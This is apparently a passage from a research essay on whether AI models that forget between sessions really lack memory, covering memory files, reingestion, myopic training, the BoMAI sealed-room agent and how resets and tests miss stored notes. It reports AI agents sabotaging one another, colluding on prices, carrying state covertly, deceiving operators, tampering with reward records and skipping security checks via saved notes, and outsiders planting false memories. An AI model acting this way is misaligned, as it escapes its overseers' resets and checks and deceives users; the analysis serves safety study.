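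Information theory also implies that the path can't carry more information than its narrowest step lets through. If a harness condenses a thousand pages of notes into one word, chosen from a list of eight, the next call can receive at most three bits of information about what the earlier calls wrote. This is a precise form of Drexler's suggestion that a compact standard format can limit what designs carry from one task to the next.

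Two calls can also agree without passing any information between them, because they share the same weights. An experimenter can test for this by changing what the earlier call wrote and checking whether the later call's output changes. If it does, information passed between them. If the two outputs match no matter what the experimenter changes in the store, the agreement comes from the weights or from something both inputs have in common.

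Codex can meet all four conditions when it edits a project's files and a later session opens them.

### When read-back is unreliable

The simulation proof assumes that the store works perfectly. Suppose instead that what a session needs to pass on reaches the next one intact 98% of the time. That is roughly what happens if each of the four conditions holds 99.5% of the time, independently of the others. After n sessions, the chance that nothing has gone wrong is

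0.98ⁿ

which is about 55% for n = 30. Nightly has only two handovers before it acts, so it would still succeed about 96% of the time. A project that depended on an unbroken chain of several hundred sessions would almost certainly fail.

However, the losses compound only when each session has to rewrite the state for the next, as nightly does with its count. If a note stays in a file and one session fails to load it, a later session can still read it. A standing instruction of this kind may be as likely to be read at the thirtieth session as at the second.

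A system can also repair errors. Suppose nightly's count were kept in three copies, each with a 2% chance of damage between sessions, and each session restored all three to the majority value. If damage to each copy is independent, the chance that the count survives 30 sessions rises from 55% with one copy to about 96.5%. The extra copies don't help if one accident deletes the whole folder.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting on a much larger scale. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate model call, which received a general strategy, the previous move and the current arrangement of the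 disks. The call returned the next move and the resulting arrangement, and both were included in the next call's input.

A model that gets one move in a thousand wrong should fail on average after about a thousand moves. So the system made several calls for each move and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. It threw out replies that were too long or had the wrong format, because these were often a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. If errors are independent, the number of votes required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At one error in a thousand, a lead of three votes would give about a 99.9% chance of completing the puzzle. The errors were not fully independent, and one move took 18 rounds to settle, but the system finished without a mistake. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that was far from the best available at the time.

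Forum advocates proposed splitting jobs in much this way for safety, yet this system completed a project of over a million dependent steps. This is direct evidence against the argument that a long project needs a model that remembers it. However, every prompt included the strategy, so the experiment shows that the calls could carry out a long plan together, but not whether they could have devised one.

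### Possible memory and actual use

The simulation proof shows that a suitable map f exists. A trained model is one particular map, and it may ignore the bits, misread them or write nonsense. Schuurmans calls the behaviour of Flan-U-PaLM "brittle". The method failed with some other models, the prompts took effort to design, and even the model that worked could not reliably follow an instruction with an "else" in it. Schuurmans expected better models to reduce these problems, and the Hanoi result suggests they have. But people designed the memory and told the model how to use it in both experiments, so neither shows a model keeping notes without being told to.

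Learning to use a writable store as memory can be hard without instructions. In *The Act of Remembering*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) studied a small game in which an agent must press a button to switch off a force that pulls it down, then climb to a cookie. The agent can't see whether the force is on. One writable bit is enough to solve the game, yet neither of the two standard learning methods they tried could use it consistently.

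Part of the problem was that the agent could write anything, including false information. If it recorded, before pressing the button, that the force was off, its next input looked like one where the cookie was easy to reach. Toro Icarte and colleagues replaced the free bit with a memory that let the agent choose only whether to save what it had just observed, which worked much better. Any agent that relies on its own notes has the same weakness, because a later call has only the note to go on, and the note may be wrong.

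A system can also come to use outside memory that nobody set out to give it. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to find a goal on a grid. In one version, each agent left a visible trail that slowly faded. The agents had no action for writing and were rewarded only for reaching the goal, not for leaving or following a trail, but they tended to earn more reward when the trail was there. At one agent size, those that could see the trail did at least as well as larger agents that could not. The evidence at other sizes was weaker, and the effect was clearest in a separate test where the researchers drew the shortest path on the grid in advance.

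These were tiny learners on toy problems, and the results don't show how often a language model would use a store unprompted. They do show that a learner can use a memory without intending to create one. An agent that edits files as part of its job changes its own later inputs, and its training may favour responding to those changes whether or not anybody thinks of the files as memory.

A system's ability to carry state doesn't show what it will do with that state. Nightly uses its two bits to keep a count its operator asked for. The same bits could record progress on a project nobody had approved, and the mathematics would be the same. Whether a model has any reason to start such a project depends on what its training selected for.

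## How state leaves a session and comes back

Nightly's operator had to supply the file that held its count. Many agent products sold in 2025 and 2026 come with such a file, and the model often chooses what to write in it. Information also leaves a session in code, email and web pages, which people keep for other reasons. To break the connection between sessions, an operator needs to know, for each route, what the model writes, what makes a later call read it, how long it lasts and who can see it.

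### Files that a session loads when it starts

At the start of each session, Claude Code loads files into the empty context window. One of them, CLAUDE.md, contains standing instructions, such as build commands and naming conventions. According to Anthropic's documentation, people normally write it, but Claude can draft it after examining the project and can add to it on request. Programmers usually share a project's CLAUDE.md with the code through version control, so their colleagues' sessions load it too. Claude Code can also read AGENTS.md, a similar file that other coding tools use.

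Claude also writes notes for itself through auto memory, a feature that is on by default when Claude Code runs on the user's own machine. It records what it thinks will be useful in a future conversation: the user's preferences and corrections, decisions and deadlines that it couldn't work out from the code, and pointers to outside sources such as an issue tracker. At the start of every conversation, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever is less. Twenty-five kilobytes is about 200,000 bits, while nightly needed two bits. The index refers to longer topic files, which Claude opens when it needs them.

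Claude Code's memory files are plain text notes that the user can read at any time. They stay on one machine until the user or Claude edits or deletes them. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but does not delete the memory files, so a note can outlast the record of the session that produced it. A user who finds a strange note a year later may have no way to learn where it came from.

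Loading a file doesn't guarantee that it has any effect. Anthropic warns that Claude treats both kinds of file as context, "not enforced configuration", and may fail to follow vague or conflicting instructions.

### One memory for chat and office tasks

On August 25, 2026, Anthropic merged the memory of its Claude chat product with the memory of Cowork, in which Claude does office tasks such as preparing budgets and slide decks. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who explains in a chat how a team defines its metrics, after which every quarterly review that Cowork prepares uses those definitions. Information from Cowork tasks also becomes available in chat.

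Claude now saves topics during the conversation, whereas the older system summarized a user's conversations once every 24 hours. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation starts with the new date, even if the user never asked Claude to remember it. Memory is on by default for individual plans and off by default for organizations. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* notes that Claude Code doesn't use the shared memory, and neither do Cowork sessions that run on the user's own computer.

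Users can open a list of Claude's short memory files, one per topic, and edit or delete each one. By default, Claude doesn't save information about sensitive subjects such as health or religion. Under the older system, deleting a conversation also removed its contents from memory. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that entries in the new system remain after the user deletes the conversation they came from, so the user has to delete them separately.

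Claude can also search paying users' past chats. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. Chat search and memory have separate switches, so old chats remain searchable when only memory is turned off. Neither applies to "incognito" chats, but on company accounts Anthropic still keeps the transcripts of those chats for at least 30 days, and the account's owners can export them.

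### Summaries of a full context

Compaction, which Codex uses when a transcript grows too long, is now a standard service for developers. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* gives two reasons to use it: the conversation has to fit in the context window, and response quality falls as a conversation grows. Claude writes the summary that replaces the earlier conversation, so from then on it works from what it chose to keep.

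The summary lasts as long as the developer's software keeps sending it, even if Anthropic keeps no copy. According to Anthropic's *Compaction*, customers with a zero-data-retention agreement can use the service without Anthropic storing their data after returning the response.

OpenAI offers outside developers the kind of encrypted item that Codex uses. Its documentation calls the service that produces the item "fully stateless", in the engineers' sense, because the developer's program stores the item and sends it back. The developer therefore keeps a record of the agent's past but can't read it. This contradicts Claim 5, that people can read whatever is carried over.

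Compaction usually extends one session and doesn't by itself carry state into another. But it can prompt a model to save text somewhere more lasting. A model-testing framework published by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, can warn a model to save material to memory before compaction begins. Text that would have disappeared with the session then goes into a file that may survive it.

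### Facts that a whole team's agents share

GitHub, which hosts software projects, gives its Copilot agents a shared memory for each repository (a project's files and their history). In an example from GitHub (2026), an agent reviewing code changes notices that a version number must match in three files. It stores this fact with a reason and references to the three lines of code. When any Copilot agent starts a new session on that repository, the software adds the most recent memories to its prompt. An agent that later changes one of the files can then update the other two, even if it works for a different person.

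Before relying on a memory, the agent is supposed to check the lines of code the memory refers to. If the code contradicts the memory, the prompt encourages the agent to store a correction. If the memory is accurate and useful, the agent can store it again with a new date. GitHub tested this by planting false memories, and the agents corrected them. Copilot can check facts about code against the code itself, but it has only its own judgment of whether a user's personal preferences still apply.

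GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026) describes a permission prompt that tells users whether a new memory entry will be a preference only they can see or a repository fact every contributor can see. Repository facts can come from proposed changes that the team rejected. According to GitHub's documentation, a check against the current code is meant to stop these facts from affecting later work unless the code supports them.

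GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) stated that Copilot's memories "automatically expire after 28 days". The later documentation applies this to unused entries and adds that each successful use may restart the 28-day period, so a fact that some agent uses every few weeks could last indefinitely. Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* explains that asking an agent to forget something only downvotes the stored entry, and that users must go to GitHub's settings to delete it permanently.

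Anthropic offers similar arrangements to companies that build their own agents. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory as a set of files that the agent handles with its ordinary tools. Several agents can share a memory store, each with its own access rights, and an audit log helps the operator trace what happened.

### Traces that ordinary work leaves

Developers built all of these stores so that later calls would read them. This kind of memory can usually be turned off, and there is usually some way to inspect or delete what it holds. Models also leave incidental traces when one task requires them to write to a file or a mailbox and another task requires a later call to read it, and turning off a product's memory does not affect these traces.

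Code is the clearest case of state outlasting a session. A coding agent's work stays in the repository, and the next agent has to read it to continue. Version control also keeps earlier versions and commit messages, which are short notes describing each change. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a model each had to translate the same program into a different language, at first without knowing about the others. The copies began to sabotage one another. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, they arranged it through commit messages and text files.

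How much information agents pass through shared code depends on the model. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a game together, those running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly kept to their own files, while those running Sonnet 5 worked much more on files that other agents had also written. Agents can also pass information through prices. In a pricing game where they couldn't communicate directly, agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

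Email spreads a model's output more widely. Android Authority's *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given Claude the ability to send Gmail messages and manage Google Drive files about a week before it merged the two memories. A sent message goes to every recipient's mailbox, and an assistant that summarizes one of those mailboxes will read it. Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi's *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* (2026) points out that a customer support chatbot's answer may similarly become part of a follow-up ticket, which another model then processes. Whoever owns the mailbox or the ticket system decides how long the text is kept.

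Once the text is on the web, anyone can read it, including a model with a search tool. The model does not have to publish the text itself. In the Bing case, users posted their own accounts of what the chatbot had said.

The slowest route, which Lin mentions, is through the training of later models. If a new model is trained on text from an earlier one, that text can influence every call to the new model without any search or file, and no one can open the weights and delete an entry. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys several research designs that would shorten this route by updating some of a model's parameters while it is in use. Resetting a deployed model of that type would mean restoring its weights too.

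| Route | What goes into it | What makes a later call read it | How long it lasts | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md | Standing instructions, mostly from people | The harness loads the file | Until someone changes it | Anyone with the project's files |
| Claude Code's auto memory | Preferences, corrections, decisions | The harness loads the index; Claude opens topic files | Until the user or Claude changes it | Users of that machine |
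| Claude's chat and Cowork memory | Topics from conversations and tasks | The product supplies it to new conversations and tasks | Until the user or an organization's owner deletes it | The user; company exports include it |
| Compaction | A summary or an encrypted item | The developer's software sends it with the next call | As long as the software keeps it | The developer, who can't read OpenAI's version |
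| Copilot's repository facts | Facts about code, with references | The software adds recent ones to the prompt | 28 days without use | Contributors to the repository |
| Code repositories | Code, documents, commit messages | An agent opens them to do its work | Usually the life of the project | Anyone with access |
| Email and tickets | Messages, replies, case notes | An assistant summarizes or answers them | Depends on the owner's policy | Senders, recipients, support staff |
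| Web pages | Articles, posts, published chats | A search or a link | Until removal, and longer in copies | Anyone |
| Training data | Any text the developer collects | No retrieval needed; it shapes the later model's weights | The life of the later model | The developer sees the data; no one can read it off the weights |

### Reingestion

Suppose a programmer has an AI model write some code on Monday. On Thursday a colleague pastes the code into a new session and asks the model to extend it. The model's Monday output is now part of its Thursday input, though neither person has turned on a memory feature. Salem and colleagues call this reingestion.

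Salem and colleagues call a model's ability to carry state between separate interactions in this way "implicit memory". Its one necessary condition is that the model eventually receives its own output as input. Ordinary work can meet three of the four conditions for a working channel, since it can involve writing the text, storing it and reading it later. The fourth is that the later call acts on what it reads. The two calls can come from different accounts, and the text can even reach a different model. Salem and colleagues give other everyday examples, such as an email assistant that drafts a message and later summarizes the thread, a teaching tool that grades an essay written with AI help, and a publishing system that translates or fact-checks an article a model wrote.

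They cite figures on AI-generated material in circulation to show that the condition is common. Language models had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in peer reviews at several leading machine-learning conferences. Of 900,000 new web pages examined in April 2025, 74.2% contained AI-generated material. Senior leaders at Microsoft and Google said that AI had written or helped to write 20% to 30% of new code. An audit of the social network X during the 2024 US presidential election found that about 12% of sampled images were AI-generated.

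These figures measure how much such material exists, not how often a model reads its own output, and most of the images on X may never reach a language model. The figure for code is the most relevant because programmers routinely give existing code back to an assistant. Salem and colleagues concede that the overall frequency is hard to quantify, and claim only that it is unrealistic to assume a deployed model never reads its own earlier output. The everyday examples are enough to support this claim, and the claim is enough to undermine a statelessness argument, which depends on later inputs being independent of earlier outputs.

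Reingestion can add information more reliably than it can remove it. Suppose someone adds a warning to a report on Tuesday and removes it on Wednesday. If a model later receives a copy with the warning, that copy shows that someone added it. A copy without the warning could be from Monday or Wednesday, so it doesn't show whether the warning was removed or had not yet been added. Because the model may not receive the latest copy, Salem and colleagues treat the channel as append-only.

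A managed store can avoid this problem by always supplying the current version. If an operator deletes an entry, the next session doesn't receive it. Deleting a sentence from one document doesn't remove the copies that people have already emailed, quoted or pasted into other files.

In most reingestion, the information is in plain view, as when a model reads a comment it once wrote in some code. But Salem and colleagues showed in experiments that people can induce models to carry state covertly in ordinary outputs. They do not claim that today's models do this unprompted, but they think future models might, because carrying information forward would help them work on documents that go through many revisions.

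### Why developers chose persistence

The 2023 forecast that developers would avoid accumulated state for the sake of reliability has largely proved wrong about products. By late 2026, memory was on by default in individual Claude and Copilot plans, and in Claude Code on users' own machines.

The most direct evidence of why companies give agents memory comes from GitHub's trials on real users. Developers merged 90% of the changes that Copilot's coding agent proposed with memory, compared with 83% without it. The benefit was smaller for the code-review agent, where 77% of the feedback on its comments was positive with memory and 75% without. A merge rate measures whether developers accept the work, which matters a great deal to a company that sells the tool. GitHub also says in its documentation that with "stateless AI," people must either keep explaining their conventions or maintain long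 instruction files by hand.

Longer tasks add to the pressure to give models memory. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* points out that the parts of a large task often depend on one another, and that people rely heavily on remembering particular events to keep such tasks organized.

The forecast was more accurate about how the systems would be built. Developers still generally freeze the weights, and most of the stored state is text that a different model could load, as the advocates had proposed. The worry about reliability was also sound. GitHub's engineers describe keeping memories valid as code changes as their core challenge, and Claude Code's size limits and Copilot's expiry dates keep old material from piling up. Developers manage accumulated state as a source of errors but have decided it is worth having. The commenter who doubted the forecast had expected personal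 assistants to be the exception, but coding agents, whose users care a great deal about reliability, also accumulate state.

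## Whether forgetting shortens what a model aims at

According to Claim 1, a model that forgets cannot carry out a long project and cannot care about later outcomes. A store that later sessions read undermines the first part. The second part needs a separate test because it conflates three properties: remembering the past, being able to affect the future, and having been selected, or being motivated, to affect it.

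Memory, the ability to affect the future, and an aim about the future can each occur without the others. A flight recorder has only memory, since it stores what happens in the cockpit but doesn't change the flight. Drexler's translation system has only the ability to affect the future. It keeps no record, and its training rewarded it only for the sentence at hand, but a clause it mistranslates in a treaty may matter for decades. A person with severe amnesia who writes an invalid will has only the aim. They don't remember last week and the will has no legal force, but they chose its words for their effect after death.

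Forgetting removes the first property. Whether it also shortens a system's horizon depends on how people trained the system and what they tell it to do.

### What training counts

In reinforcement learning, developers divide training into episodes, such as one game or one task. The training algorithm then makes actions more likely if they led to high reward within the episode. For an action at step t, it typically counts

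r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

and stops at the end of the episode. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets the weight of later rewards. Researchers call training myopic when it leaves later consequences out of this sum. At γ = 0 only the current step's reward counts. At γ = 1 every reward up to the end of the episode counts equally, and nothing after it counts at all.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) says that in language-model training, an episode ends when the model produces its end-of-response token. For agents that work in many steps, *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes a common setup in which reward comes only at the end of the episode and γ is 1. Such training is myopic between episodes but not within them, so if one coding task takes hundreds of calls, the first call can be rewarded for a result that arrives only with the last.

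*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) compares the simplest case to a contextual bandit, a problem in which a learner receives an input, makes one choice and collects one reward. The standard version assumes that the choice doesn't affect the next input, but it can when the model is able to write to its environment.

*Position* (2026), a paper on language models and their users' well-being, treats the short horizon as a drawback. It criticises developers for training on judgments of which response is better within a single session. This favours replies that soothe and agree, even when some discomfort would leave the user better off later.

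A model's memory doesn't determine how far into the future its training rewards extend. An algorithm can store every past episode and still count only the current episode's rewards, and developers could use rewards that arrive a year later to train a model that remembers nothing.

Myopic training also doesn't remove long-range aims that a model already has. Suppose one model completes a task, and another completes it equally well and leaves a note that will be useful next month. If the note doesn't lower the reward, training favours neither model. Drexler expected training to select against such extras because they use resources, but a one-line note uses very few.

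### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out what a very capable agent needs besides a short horizon to be safe. Their agent, BoMAI (for "Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence"), is a mathematical construction that would take far too much computation to run. It sits in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the agent receives zero reward for all remaining steps, and the episode ends before the door opens.

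The argument has four steps.

1. The agent chooses actions only to maximize its reward in the current episode.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then the operator has already given all the episode's rewards.
4. So changing the outside world does nothing to increase the reward the agent is maximizing.

BoMAI remembers earlier episodes, and at the start of each new one it uses their whole history to pick the most probable account of how the world works. One episode can also affect the next through the outside world, because the operator can leave, act on what the agent wrote, and return. The agent therefore has both a memory and an environment it can write to, and the argument for its safety doesn't require removing either.

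The argument requires both the episodic reward and the room. If the agent maximized its total reward over all future episodes, the room would no longer be enough, because the agent could gain by persuading the operator to do something outside the room that made later rewards easier to get.

If the reward stays episodic but the room has a link to the outside, such as an internet connection, an action can change something outside that changes the reward before the episode ends. For example, the agent might pay someone to break in and take over the operator's keyboard. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), a longer version of the work, makes this point about a variant of the agent that tries to improve the operator's predictions. Without the box, this variant would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with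 a better predictor.

The protection depends on whether an effect can get out and come back before the episode ends. A very short episode limits that even without a sealed room, but an agent that works on one task for a day with network access has a long episode and no room. The sealed room is also a demanding standard. Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum in each gap. If a sensor detects a leak, the apparatus erases the computer's memory and blows itself up.

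Even a perfect room leaves a loophole, because the computer has to record the rewards somewhere. An agent might suppose that the number in the computer's memory counts, rather than the number the operator typed. Both suppositions fit the agent's experience equally well as long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory. An agent that made the first supposition could try to trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that would alter the record.

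To close the loophole, Cohen and colleagues make the agent favour accounts of the world that need little working memory during an episode. They assume that any accurate account in which outside events affect the reward needs extra memory. Under this assumption, they prove that the agent will probably end up with an account in which interfering with outside events is useless. Their evidence for the assumption, which they call preliminary, is a comparison of ten simulated tasks in which larger environments tended to go with larger networks.

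An earlier version of the proof used a device called an "amnesia antechamber". In the forum discussion *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a commenter doubted that the theorem needed any forgetting mechanism, and the version published in 2020 doesn't use one.

BoMAI could still deceive its operator within an episode, since it earns reward for answers the operator finds convincing. The design limits only what it has reason to do outside the episode.

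### A choice that sets the next step's conditions

BoMAI's room removes the incentive to change the outside world. Most myopic training leaves such an incentive in place and relies on the learner not to respond to it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how reliable this is in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, using far simpler learners than today's agents. They call an incentive "hidden" when it exists but the learner behaves as if it did not.

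In the main test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but it plays against its own previous choice.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next step's reward by one point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Cooperating is worthwhile if the next step's reward counts more than half as much as the current one. The researchers set this weight, γ, to 0, so a properly myopic agent should defect. They wanted the agent to defect because that shows it is not giving up reward now to improve its own future conditions.

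This agent has no memory when it acts. In the main version, its whole policy is one number, the probability of defecting, and it receives no observations, so it has no information about its previous action. The environment stores that action as one bit, which affects the reward.

Krueger and colleagues compared several ways of training it.

| Training method, all with γ = 0 | Result |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE, a standard method that makes rewarded actions more likely | Almost always learned to defect |
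| REINFORCE plus population-based training | Often learned to cooperate, especially with large populations and frequent selection |
| REINFORCE plus a second REINFORCE loop that counts the last T steps | Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1 |
| Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value | Mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, from a specially chosen start; without such a start, always defected |

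Population-based training runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts the copies' settings. The second REINFORCE loop is easy to explain because it adds up rewards over several steps, so it counts the benefit of having cooperated.

The population result is stranger, because selection used only the reward on the final step of each interval, yet cooperation appeared even when an interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues attribute this partly to correlation. An agent that usually defects has usually just defected, so its reward is low on almost any step used for selection. An agent that usually cooperates benefits from its own earlier cooperation. The same correlation distorted Q-learning's estimates, and in the failed runs it rated the two actions about equally and kept cooperating roughly 80%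 to 90% of the time.

The researchers also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner inherits the conditions it leaves behind. This brought cooperation close to the level of plain REINFORCE, although cooperation still reached 20% at times with ten learners and selection at every step. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made predictions more accurate but also caused larger changes in the users' interests and in the mix of users, and swapping did not help.

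These results suggest that a system can aim at outcomes it won't be there to register. An agent that registered nothing gave up immediate reward for better conditions later, because part of its training selected for that result. The results don't show how often this happens in large models. The environments were deliberately simple so that a learner would act on any incentive the training revealed, and the Q-learning failures needed a contrived start.

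The lesson for language models is mainly to look at how developers choose which version to release, as well as how they train it. A developer might train several versions of a model on single conversations and then release the one whose users come back most over a month. Although the training would be myopic, this choice would act as the outer loop and select for results over the whole month. *Position* lists retention goals among the incentives that companies already have.

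### Training that reaches across episodes

More recent work on language models often deliberately lengthens the horizon. Developers who want an agent to keep useful notes have a reason to do this, because a note typically helps only later. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) trains a model to keep notes for a second model that judges whether an agent's behaviour is safe. When each note was rewarded only for the current judgment, the first model discarded details that would matter several turns later. The researchers therefore also give each note credit for later correct judgments, multiplying that credit by γ for each turn of delay. If γ were 0.9, a correct judgment ten turns later would count for about a third as much as an immediate one.

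*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes an agent that attempts the same task several times. The environment resets before each attempt, but the transcript of all earlier attempts stays in the context window. Success is measured over the whole series, so a failed first attempt can be worthwhile if it reveals how the task works. Resetting the environment therefore doesn't shorten this agent's horizon.

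An experiment in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) helps to separate the effects of memory from those of training. The researchers took agents trained with an ordinary method, gave them records of their earlier attempts and written reflections on those attempts, and compared them with agents trained across episodes by the researchers' own method, LAMER. The figures are percentage success rates within three attempts at two puzzles and a simulated shopping task.

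| | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no record of earlier attempts | 44.1 | 55.1 | 75.2 |
| Ordinary training, with the record | 47.9 | 60.4 | 74.0 |
| LAMER | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Adding memory changed scores little, and slightly lowered them on the shopping task. Training across episodes made a much larger difference. The scores measure how well agents exploit their past attempts, not what the agents aim at, but they suggest that adding memory to an already trained model doesn't give it the habits that training with memory would.

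Some researchers want a model to act with foresight without rewarding it for distant results. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, 2025) trains each step on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves later prospects. The model learns to take steps that look useful to the overseer. It gains nothing from an obscure strategy that succeeds later, because later rewards are not credited to earlier steps. Even strictly myopic training can therefore produce far-sighted behaviour, with a horizon that comes from the overseer's judgment, and erasing the model's memory afterwards would not undo it.

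### Whether power-seeking needs a running score

A stateless system can still keep a running total if it can write to its environment. It can store the total in a file, and a bank account holds one even if the system keeps no notes. The forum advocate who traced power-seeking to a running total assumed that a stateless system has nowhere to keep one.

A number in a file doesn't by itself make a model try to raise it. A model could read a balance at the start of every session for a year and treat it only as information about the business.

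A score affects what a system aims at only if something connects it to the system's choices. Training can do this by using changes in the score as reward, and so can an instruction to increase the score. With such an instruction, starting a fresh instance each morning doesn't prevent the system from pursuing a higher score over many days, because each instance reads the same instruction and the latest score.

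The software around a model can also make the connection, without any change to the weights. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that store each past task with their response and a score, then use the scores to choose which past responses to consult on new tasks. Once the score affects what the agent reuses, it becomes "a reward-like signal". The score often comes from the agent itself or from a closely related model. Over many tasks, the system drifts towards whatever scores highly, even though the model hasn't changed since its developers tested it.

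That drift does not necessarily lengthen the horizon. If the software grades only the task just finished, selection favours responses that look good on that task. If it instead graded each note by how well later tasks went, selection would favour notes that shape later tasks, much as the training in the shadow-memory work does. A store with a rule for selecting among its contents is itself a learning process, and its horizon depends on what the rule rewards.

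The advocate was right that a system has no selection pressure to improve its later position if no later position ever counts in its favour. But whether later positions count depends on training, instructions and selection rules, so erasing the model's memory doesn't ensure that they don't.

### Aims in the weights and in the input

A model can have a time horizon before it receives its first note. Developers train language models on text by people who save for retirement, plan campaigns and write wills, so a model can learn patterns of long-range choice that no later training rewarded. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports finding a preference between sooner and later outcomes in a model's internal activity, and shifting it in both directions by altering that activity. Clearing a transcript does not change the weights that produce such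 a preference.

An input can also state a time horizon. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave several models tests like those economists use to measure people's patience, and measured how far each model's choices moved between prompts that stressed the future and prompts that stressed the present. Neither study shows that models pursue distant outcomes in practice, because choosing a later payoff in a test is very different from working towards one for months. But both show that a model can favour a later outcome over a sooner one without any memory of earlier sessions.

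A model that can write to its environment can use what it stores to pursue a distant outcome, but being able to store information doesn't by itself give it a motive to do so. Erasing the model's memory won't stop it from aiming at distant outcomes if that tendency is in its weights, or if the harness (the software that runs the model) puts a long-term goal back into the input at the start of every session.

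Nightly's instructions gave it such a horizon before it had any storage. Its two bits of storage changed how often it succeeded, but the operator would have to change the instructions to change its goal.

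## Why tests and resets of the model miss what the store holds

Most agent tests begin with an empty or specially prepared store. Dokme, Avsian and Heck note in *SecondChance* (2026) that three widely used agent benchmarks "start every episode from a clean state". In the benchmarks that *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) reviews, the agent's memory generally doesn't change during the run. But an agent that has worked for a company for six months begins each session with a store that hundreds of earlier sessions have changed. This matters for Claim 2, that behaviour in tests carries over to deployment, and for Claim 3, that a reset returns the system to a known condition.

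### Two distributions of inputs

Let v(x) be the probability that the model misbehaves on input x. While the weights stay frozen, v is the same function in testing and in deployment. How often the model actually misbehaves also depends on how often each input occurs:

failure rate in tests = Σ P_test(x) v(x)

failure rate in deployment = Σ P_use(x) v(x)

In a test, the harness builds x from a clean store s₀, but in deployment it builds x from the store as all earlier calls have left it. P_use therefore shifts over time and depends partly on what the model has written.

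Freezing a model's weights guarantees the same response to the same input, apart from randomness in sampling, but the inputs in deployment can still differ from those in the tests. Suppose 30% of deployed calls include stored material unlike anything in the tests. Even if the model never fails on the kinds of input the testers used, it could still fail on up to 30% of deployed calls.

Monroe's detector for unfamiliar inputs might catch some of these, but it would rarely catch a harmful note that looks ordinary. For example, a note saying that a check is unreliable and can be skipped looks like many comments programmers write, and it is sometimes true.

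### One bad note in a hundred sessions

Suppose each session of a coding agent has a 1% chance of leaving a note that makes every later session misbehave. For example, a security check might fail because of a network fault, and the agent might record that the check can be skipped. The session that writes the note still does its own work properly.

Testers run 3,000 single sessions, each with a fresh store. No session misbehaves, because there is no note to read. By the formula behind Claim 2, the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. But in about 30 sessions the model writes the note to the store, which the testers then delete.

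In deployment the sessions share one store. The chance that it contains such a note after n sessions is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 10% after 10 sessions, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. On average, about 37% of the first 100 sessions misbehave. The testers' arithmetic was correct, but it gave the failure rate for first sessions only.

The 1% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that every later session reads the note and acts on it. If sessions acted on it only half the time, about 18% of the first 100 would misbehave. An expiry date like Copilot's might not help much, since each use of a note can renew the date.

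Suppose the operator notices the problem at session 101 and restarts the model. Session 102 has the same weights and reads the same note, so it misbehaves too. If the operator instead restores a copy of the store from before the note, the misbehaviour stops, although each new session still has a 1% chance of starting it again.

### When an outsider plants the note

Experiments can measure how likely a session is to save a bad note, and how likely later sessions are to load it and act on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hidden in Memory* for false memories planted by an outsider. In their tests, a user asks an assistant to work with a document that somebody else has written or altered. The document contains text meant to make the assistant save a false statement about the user. The researchers then start a new conversation without the document and check whether the false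 memory returns and affects the assistant's behaviour.

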